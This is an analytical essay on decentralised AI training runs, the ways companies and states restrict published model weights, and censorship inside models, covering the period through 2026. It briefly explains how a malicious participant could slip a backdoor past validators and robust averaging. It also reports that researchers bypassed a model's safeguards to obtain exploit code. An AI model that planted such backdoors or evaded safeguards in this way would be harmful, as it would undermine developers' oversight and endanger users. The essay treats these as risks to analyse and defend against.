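Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by who coordinates them, which none of these methods determines. They reserve the term distributed training for runs in which a central party coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central party coordinates them. Both use the same algorithms, so readers can't tell from a claim that a model was trained "over the internet" whether a company could have stopped the run.

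Kryś and colleagues also distinguish two ways a central party can keep control. It can run the server that combines the updates, or assign the work and monitor the machines. A project can remove one and keep the other. As of July 2025, they knew of no fully decentralised training system.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, set out what a fully decentralised system would need. Alexander Long also works at Pluralis, and he lists five requirements:

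- **Low communication:** ordinary internet connections are fast enough.
- **Sharding:** the network can train models much larger than any participant's machine can hold.
- **Elastic membership:** participants can join or leave at any time without disrupting the run.
- **Tolerance of malicious nodes:** training continues even if some participants try to sabotage it. Long takes this to rule out a master server, since an attacker could target it.
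- **Mixed hardware:** participants can have chips and connections of different speeds.

In 2024, Long found systems that met some of these requirements but none that met all five, and that still seems to be true. Pluralis has since built a system that largely meets four, but it relies on a gatekeeper to keep hostile participants out. Covenant-72B had better defences against bad updates, but it needed a central validator and every participant had to hold the whole model.

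### Catching bad updates

Tolerating malicious participants is the hardest of Long's requirements, and paying for updates makes it harder because people can profit by sending fake ones without doing the computation. Macrocosmos opened a training run to anyone in June 2025, and Cruz reports that overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

The simplest defence is to change how the network averages updates. Suppose 19 workers want to change a weight by about 0.01 and one sends 1,000. The average is about 50, which would wreck the model, while the median is still 0.01. Robust averaging uses the median, discards outliers or limits the size of any one contribution. Covenant-72B's training limited contributions by scaling updates relative to their median size. Long cites a method with a mathematical guarantee as long as no more than about 9% of the nodes are malicious. He also warns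 that such guarantees are weaker than they seem, since attackers have found ways to make the resulting models useless, and that the methods do not apply to models split between participants.

Another defence is recomputation, in which a checker repeats a sample of a worker's calculations and compares the results. Repeating all of them would double the computation. The checker must also accept small differences, because different chips round numbers differently, and a careful cheat could hide a small change within that margin.

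Covenant-72B checked whether the work was useful with a test that took less computation. A validator measured the model's error before and after applying a worker's update, both on a little text from the worker's assigned share and on a little other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the validator gave the worker a negative score, because the worker had probably copied someone else's update or ignored its own data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them.

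This test would probably miss a backdoor. A worker could train on its share of the data plus a few hundred poisoned documents, and its update would still help the model predict ordinary text. Robust averaging would not reliably catch the backdoor either, because the update need not be unusually large.

Networks can also require a deposit, or stake, which a worker loses if a check exposes cheating. To deter cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed what the worker would save by cheating. If faking an hour's work saves $50 and the network checks one update in 50, the deposit has to be more than $2,500. A deposit that large would keep out many honest volunteers, but it would not stop a government willing to lose the money to plant a backdoor.

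### What the runs have produced

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens in 2024. Approved participants provided up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips in groups of eight. The groups synchronised every 100 steps, spending about 38 minutes on computation and then 8 on communication. Lidin and colleagues later found that the model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as a much smaller Alibaba model trained with a similar amount of computation, so the low score is due more to limited computation than to training over the internet.

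Nous Research, another start-up, followed in 2025 with Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on its Psyche network. Nous Research also admitted only approved participants. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* described the run as proof that the network worked and announced a move "from provability to performance". Hermes 4.3 was the first production model that Nous Research fine-tuned entirely on Psyche, but ByteDance had already done the expensive part, training the base model, in the usual way.

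Fine-tuning suits scattered computers better than pretraining does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation but little communication, so volunteers can do it with slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announced a run of this kind in 2025 that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, the run started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and more than 800 nodes contributed. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

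Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the strongest evidence that strangers can pretrain a large model together. It was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, and anyone with the hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed, with no more than 20 in any round. Synchronising took an average of 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation. The model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion weights and a slightly larger token budget. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than K2 on competition mathematics but clearly lower on school-level word problems. It was weak by 2026 standards. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but that it was now a bit old-fashioned.

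The developers, Covenant AI, kept several kinds of control. They chose the data, prepared it in advance and fine-tuned the finished model themselves. The validator decided which updates counted, and all the updates passed through storage at one company, Cloudflare. In April 2026 the team left Bittensor and dismissed the network's decentralisation as theatre, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The departure could not remove anyone's access to the model, because Covenant AI had published the final weights and versions from earlier in training. Another group with enough chips could set up a new validator and continue training from any of them. Those published versions may matter more than the blockchain for resisting control.

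People with far less hardware could help train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages. Over 40 days in 2026, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, helped train it on 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 instances of nodes joining and 607 of nodes leaving during the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a central cluster, and the model's training error stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

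But the run depended heavily on Pluralis. Its server admitted each participant and assigned it a stage. Only Pluralis' machines averaged the weights, because an unreliable volunteer could have spoiled a round. The company also ran the first and last stages itself, so if it had quit halfway through, the other contributors would not have had a complete model between them. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized". Early on, Pluralis' dashboard showed that the company's own machines supplied 92% of the computing power, though the share may have changed later. A large number of participants can therefore be misleading. An earlier Pluralis run attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips but got through only 36.6 billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a September 2026 test of a model with 13 billion weights, in which participants passed data directly to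 one another instead of through central coordinating machines.

The largest model so far is Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights divided into 16 stages. Macrocosmos ran three copies of each stage, one per chip, on 48 chips in five American data centres. The model trained about 65% as fast as it would have with the same chips in one place. Macrocosmos rented all the chips itself and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At the speed Cruz reports, about 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years, so a useful model of this size would need a much bigger network.

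Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes training a model through a contest instead of shared updates. The contest ran on the part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had left. Contestants downloaded the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. An evaluator ran both versions on the same text, and the challenger won if it predicted that text better by a set margin. In 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The final model has 8.6 billion weights and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which is eight times its size.

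A contest doesn't require fast connections or trust in how anyone trained. However, each contestant must be able to train the whole model alone, so the contest pools people's ideas more than their chips. The organisers still set the model's design and the text used for judging. Nobody has documented what the contestants trained on or whether it included benchmark questions, so the scores are hard to interpret. The missing records are also a safety problem, because any winner could have inserted a backdoor that later winners unknowingly passed on.

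| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | MMLU | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes at once | 32.7% | Admission, code, choice of data |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2% | Admission, code, choice of data |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 67.1% | Validator, code, choice of data, storage |
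| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributor nodes | No score published with the run | Admission, code, choice of data, averaging, first and last stages |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 chips that the developer rented | Stopped too early to test | Everything |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Open contest, 203 winning entries | 75.3% | Model design, evaluator, text for judging |

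### Could payment gather more chips than a company owns?

Long believes that a network that pays its contributors could bring together far more computing power than any company. He accepts that volunteers alone could not. Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, with a peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its computers, and those computers used an average of about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022. Meta's chips would use 0.24 gigawatts at full power, about a seventieth as much.

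Epoch AI starts from the same two precedents and reaches a much more modest result. It puts Folding@home's peak somewhat higher, at 2.4 exaFLOPS, and estimates that 100 days at that rate would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. For Bitcoin, it uses the value of the network's equipment instead of electricity use. That equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for about one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

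Long's and Epoch AI's estimates differ so much because AI chips cost far more per watt than Bitcoin machines. Bitcoin machines cannot train a model, so contributors would have to buy different ones, which makes money the better measure. By that measure, a paid network as large as Bitcoin could match one very large data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists plans for two sites on that scale, a 1.5-gigawatt one for xAI and a 1.2-gigawatt one for OpenAI.

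Bitcoin is also easier to build than a jointly trained model. Its machines guess numbers independently and exchange almost no data. The network can pay their owners in currency it creates, whereas a model's contributors need the model to earn money. If the weights are public, any host can sell access without paying the people who trained the model. Long concludes that a paid network must keep its weights secret, even from its own members. Such a network might attract the most computing power, but its model would not have open weights.

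Actual runs are far below these ceilings. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. The most powerful active network it could find had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a leading data centre. The computation used in decentralised training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough chips to sustain that growth and does not expect them to catch up this decade.

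The 2026 runs give more reason for doubt. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had given for the 2025 runs. Pluralis-8B took about a twentieth of that. In April, BlockEden.xyz reported that Covenant's successors on Bittensor were planning a model with a trillion weights. In August they released Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion. If the leading companies' training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, their lead is now closer to ten thousandfold. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center based on 36 interviews, found working alternatives to the big companies in most of the AI industry, but not in chip manufacturing or the largest training runs.

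Better algorithms will not close the gap on their own, because companies can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any useful advance quickly, and DiLoCo itself came from one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, adapts the method so that one broken chip does not hold up a large training run. Groups of chips train independently, and a central synchroniser combines the updates of whichever groups are ready. Google can rely on a central synchroniser because it owns all the machines. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single synchronised group did useful work 40% of the time, while sixteen independent groups did so 86% of the time.

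Long answers that an open network has an advantage too, since a company can lend it clusters but outsiders cannot add their chips to a company's private run. This is true, though a company that joined would gain influence over the project, especially if votes depended on contributions.

A community that can accept a weaker model has better prospects. Training Covenant-72B took about 33,000 machine-hours on machines with eight B200 chips each, judging by the batch sizes and timings Lidin and colleagues report. At Cruz's price, that would cost around $1.6 million, not counting the updates that the validator rejected. A foundation or a large cooperative could raise that much, and if it spread the work among many owners, no single cloud company could stop the training. It would still depend on Nvidia for the chips and on governments to allow their sale. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls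 on chips to remain effective, because distributed training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number needed.

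## How companies and states restrict published weights

If a community keeps its trained model's weights on its own servers, one order to whoever runs those servers can cut off every user. A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can end. If the community publishes the weights instead, the authorities would have to find the copies one at a time.

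### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

In a letter to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department restricted the export of two of the company's AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government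 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the day the letter arrived that it was disabling both models for all customers.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something it could previously export freely. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not normally publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was unprecedented because it shut out every foreigner.

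The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Every model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, anyone with a copy of Kimi kept an ability that the order took away from Anthropic's customers.

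On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Before public access returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It succeeded in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government broader early access to future models and their safeguards.

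The legal basis for the order was doubtful, because Anthropic's customers never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether giving them remote access counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the Commerce Department has usually taken "releasing" to mean providing something that reveals the technology, such as source code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

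Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed within hours. A company with servers, staff and other business in a country will usually comply before contesting an order, so a government can stop a hosted model even when its legal claim is weak.

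### If people had already downloaded the model

The Commerce Department would have had a stronger legal case for restricting published weights, but much less power to do so. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would have affected few people besides the company's foreign employees.

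If Anthropic had instead put the weights on a public hub on 9 June, the same order could still have made it close its own service, delete its download page and keep foreign engineers away from the next version. But an "is informed" letter goes to a particular company, so Commerce would have had to send separate letters to the American cloud companies and hubs that also had the model. The licence requirement covered re-exports, which might have made it illegal for those companies to send the file abroad. Someone in Brazil who already had a copy could have kept using it, and neither Commerce nor Anthropic could have switched it off. Anthropic's repair would not have reached that copy, since the new classifier runs on the company's servers.

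The Commerce Department might also have lost its legal authority. US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exemption even for a hosted model. The argument is much stronger for a file that anyone can download.

A US developer is most exposed just before publication, because the exemption covers only what is already public. If the developer receives a letter the day before a planned release, Commerce can argue that posting the weights online would itself be an export. A community could reduce this risk by publishing intermediate versions throughout training, as some of the decentralised projects did, so that the last version adds little to what people already have.

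The order also made open weights more attractive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised it as a model any business could run on its own hardware, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer could have trained a model in response to a letter sent that Friday, so the order can explain the marketing better than the releases. In a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August, senators warned that the administration's unpredictable approach was giving companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

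### What developers and hubs can do

Developers often attach a licence to their weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai gave up nearly all control over how people use it. Meta's Llama licence forbids some uses, but Meta would find the ban hard to enforce.

Developers may struggle to enforce a licence on weights because it is unclear whether anyone owns them. US copyright protects works with a human author, and an algorithm sets the weights. A developer can treat the licence as a contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a person who got the file from a stranger may not have agreed. The developer is also unlikely to discover a breach if the model runs on a private server. Licence terms therefore mostly restrain large companies, whose lawyers read them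 and whose products may reveal which model they use. The terms would do little to stop a foreign army, and the alleged Chinese military use of Llama is consistent with this.

A developer can also send a takedown notice under copyright law, as rights holders have done with datasets. American websites usually comply, because this protects them from lawsuits over what their users upload. Meta tried this in 2023 with the first LLaMA model. It had offered the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them on a file-sharing network where users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta later had the code-hosting site GitHub remove a tool for downloading the weights. By then volunteers had already written software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. No website held the only copy, so no takedown notice could have ended the sharing. In July 2023 Meta released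 the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Model hubs can remove files on their own initiative or because a government orders it. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model. Removal would disrupt users at first, since many programs download their models from the hub automatically. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, but users then need a way to check that nobody has tampered with it. Developers can provide one by publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. A community that stores copies in several countries and publishes the checksums widely would lose little if one hub removed its model.

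A developer can restrict a published model most effectively by withholding the next version, which it can do without involving a court or a model-hosting site. Existing copies still work, but without a successor they fall further behind newer models every month. Community governance helps most against this tactic, because one company cannot end the series by changing its mind if members decide on releases and hold the data and code needed for the next version.

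### American rules on open weights

The US government has so far exempted published weights from rules written for private ones. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were publicly available. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

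The exemption was made for practical reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can contain the worldwide spread of weights once they are public. An earlier Just Security essay likewise argued that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and recommended choosing how to release each model according to its risks. This is a good argument against trying to control copies of published weights, but a weaker one against controls that apply before publication, when there is only one holder.

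President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns the stage before models are released. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), its main element is a voluntary arrangement for developers and the government to examine how new models affect cybersecurity. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says developers would give the government certain models up to 30 days before other partners get them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that officials use a classified set of tests to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

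The detailed framework that officials showed AI companies in August left out open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering including open models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a community that wanted to rely on the exemption could not read it.

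Exempting open-weight releases is odd, because nobody can reverse them and testing beforehand is therefore more valuable for them than for closed models. The administration may have had commercial reasons. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Chinese developers have little reason to seek Washington's favour, so a voluntary scheme would not have covered them anyway.

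### How a ban could work without erasing a copy

Some American officials have tried to restrict Chinese open-weight models in other ways. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025:

- Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
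- Commerce also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.
- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. The idea returned in July 2026 after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The officials backed off after Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies objected, partly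 through the July open letter. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions, though Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips and servers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

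These plans would have worked without deleting any copies of the weights, because most people depend on a host, or on a product from a company that uses one, and governments can enforce rules against those companies. If the government forbade American cloud companies to serve Kimi, their customers would quickly lose access to it there. Some could rent plain servers and install the weights themselves, so a thorough ban would also have to cover businesses that use the model. The government could enforce that ban with audits, fines and reports from employees.

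A liability rule could have nearly the same effect while leaving hosting legal. To keep hosting a model, a cloud company would have to guarantee that it was secure and pay for any breach, although nobody can currently inspect billions of weights and rule out a hidden backdoor. A careful company would probably drop the model, and a small host might be unable to get insurance. If the government applied the rule to all open weights, it would hurt a community's model as much as a Chinese one, because the community could not promise to cover much of the host's losses.

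The Entity List mainly governs what people may send to a listed company. Someone who downloads Kimi from a hub sends Moonshot nothing, so a listing might not cut off American access to the companies' models, although Axios' source said it effectively would. A listing would still make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and would frighten its American customers. The supply-chain powers are better suited to banning use, because the government designed them to keep risky foreign technology out of the country.

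Restrictions have already become law in government purchasing. Section 1532 of the defence act for the 2026 financial year bans certain Chinese and Russian AI systems from government use and names DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Such rules can also affect private companies, because a contractor that must keep a model out of its government work may find it simpler to drop the model everywhere. One of Axios' sources called the combination of purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure "slower and more durable" than a ban.

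Any ban on use would have gaps. It would not bind hosts in other countries, and use inside a private building would be hard to detect because a server running Kimi looks much like any other server. The government would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Rio's city government, for example, made one of Qwen's many derivatives. A ban on every descendant of a Chinese model would hit many American and European projects, but a company could get around a ban on only the originals by fine-tuning one slightly and renaming it. Communities that start from Chinese weights to save money take on the legal risk that a ban would cover their models.

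### China's choice

The Chinese government could do more to restrict future open weights than the American government can, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones. It has encouraged these releases so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, examines a speech that President Xi Jinping gave on 17 July. Xi called for openness and sharing, which many observers took as a promise that the releases would continue, and then spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability". Webster notes that Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and that China's rules on generative AI give the two equal weight. In August, Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance development and security for open models.

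Export catalogues, such as China's draft of 16 October 2026, could be used to restrict the publication of model weights. They list technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its catalogue, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

A catalogue's effect on AI models depends on whether "export" covers posting weights on a public website, and whether it covers answering a foreign customer through an API. A rule that covered only weights would push Chinese companies towards the American practice of keeping weights closed, so foreigners could still pay for answers but couldn't get copies of the models. A rule that also covered API access would cut off foreign customers of the hosted services. A draft has no legal force until the government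 adopts it. Chinese developers still led in open weights in early December.

The Chinese government may not need a catalogue to stop companies from publishing weights. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have their staff and main offices in China, so officials could tell them to stop. For communities elsewhere that build on Chinese weights, this is a bigger danger than an American ban on use, because it would end the supply of new Chinese models to every country at once.

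### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, a developer could fight a ban on publication by arguing that weights are speech. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring permission to publish. If courts accepted the argument, a licence requirement for releasing weights would be very hard to defend. If they instead saw weights as closer to a machine, Congress could regulate them much as it regulates other dangerous products.

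The argument starts from a 1990s dispute about encryption, which Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share the program and a paper describing it, and the department refused. Bernstein sued and won. A federal appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the panel ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though later courts have often followed its reasoning.

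In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court said it also protects a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. But the court still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and any effect on speech was incidental. So even if weights were speech, a government that restricted them because of what they can do might still win in court.

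Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech. People read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it with elaborate tools. Weights mainly control what a computer does. He compares them with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to rule on. He also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but this does not make a padlock speech.

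He accepts two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest regulation, a court would have to consider the message. A ban might also interfere with people's right to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code were not speech. He thinks the second exception seldom matters, because most people use models through a company's service and do not need the weights.

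The other side puts more emphasis on the people who make and use models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on two rights that the Supreme Court has recognised: the right to receive information, whatever its source, and the right to editorial control, which the court confirmed for online platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*. He argues that developers make similar editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's aims and limits. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) addresses open models directly, arguing that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use.

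Rozenshtein is more convincing about the file itself. A list of numbers is not expressive like an essay just because its author made choices, since car designers make choices too. But later events have weakened his answer on users' rights. He wrote in 2024 that people could use a hosted model instead, and in June 2026 the government cut off hundreds of millions of users from a hosted model in one evening. If hosted access can end that quickly, a private copy may be the only dependable way to receive a model's output, and a ban on weights would burden users much more than he assumed. A community-governed model might also have a stronger editorial claim than most, especially if the community's members had debated and voted on its values.

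Courts could rule on restrictions without deciding exactly what weights are. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the legal status of weights unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court required such protections in 1965 for films that needed a censor's approval. The censor had to decide quickly and prove that a ban was justified, and a court had to review the decision promptly. The June letter to Anthropic met none of these standards. It took effect immediately, arrived in secret and gave no specific reasons.

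A court victory would protect publication only in the United States, and only from the government. It would not require Hugging Face to store a file, Meta to release another model, or China to allow exports.

### Which measures reach what

People who want to restrict an open-weight model may aim to remove existing copies, keep the model out of ordinary business and public use, or prevent the next release. The table lists the measures with the greatest overall reach first.

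| Measure | Existing copies | Lawful mass use | Future releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds the next version | No effect | Declines as the old model ages | Ends that developer's releases |
| State requires a licence before publication, including through an export catalogue | No effect | Little effect at first | Can stop developers in that country |
| State bans hosting and business use, or makes hosts liable | No effect on private copies | Ends most of it in that country | Makes new models less profitable |
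| State bans government purchases | No effect | Stops official use and discourages contractors | Small effect |
| Hub removes files, with or without a takedown notice | Removes only the hub's own copies | Disrupts it until other sites offer the files | Little effect |
| Developer enforces licence terms | No effect | Restrains large companies | Little effect |
| State offers voluntary testing | No effect | No effect | None while open models are exempt |

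The first two rows rank above a ban on use because a model that nobody replaces loses most of its users in every country within a year or two anyway. A hosting ban works faster, but only within the country that imposes it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

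The table's order is also roughly a community's order of priorities. Storing copies in several countries costs little and protects against removal from hubs and takedowns. Withstanding a hosting ban requires hosts in more than one country, or a model small enough for members to run themselves. The hardest task is to keep producing new versions when a company or government does not want them.

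## Censorship inside the weights and the power to retrain

Even if a government cannot recall published weights, it may still influence the model's answers because the developer trained the model under that government's rules. A community that builds on such weights can retrain its copy, but a host that serves the community's model to the public can also retrain it.

### Where censorship can sit

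A model may fail to explain a banned protest because its training data lacks reports of it. The developer may have left them out, or censors may have deleted them before anyone collected the text. Alternatively, the weights may contain plenty of information about the protest, but fine-tuning has trained the model to refuse the question or recite an official line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a complete refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive answer "soft" censorship.

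A host can censor a model without changing its weights. It can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally don't see. It can also filter questions and answers.

| Place | What users get | Does it travel with the weights? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing training data | Vague or invented answers | Yes | Someone with the missing text and the hardware to train on it |
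| Fine-tuning | Refusals or a stock official answer | Yes | Anyone able to retrain the weights |
| System prompt | Refusals or changes of subject | Only if the developer ships it alongside them | Anyone who runs the model |
| Host's filter | An error message or a blocked answer | No | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested how well models read company reports and revealed a host's filter by accident. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 financial questions meant for Kimi K2.6, labelling them "high risk". Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when the researchers sent the same requests through another company's proxy, so the refusals came from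 Moonshot's API rather than the model's weights.

### China's rules on what models say

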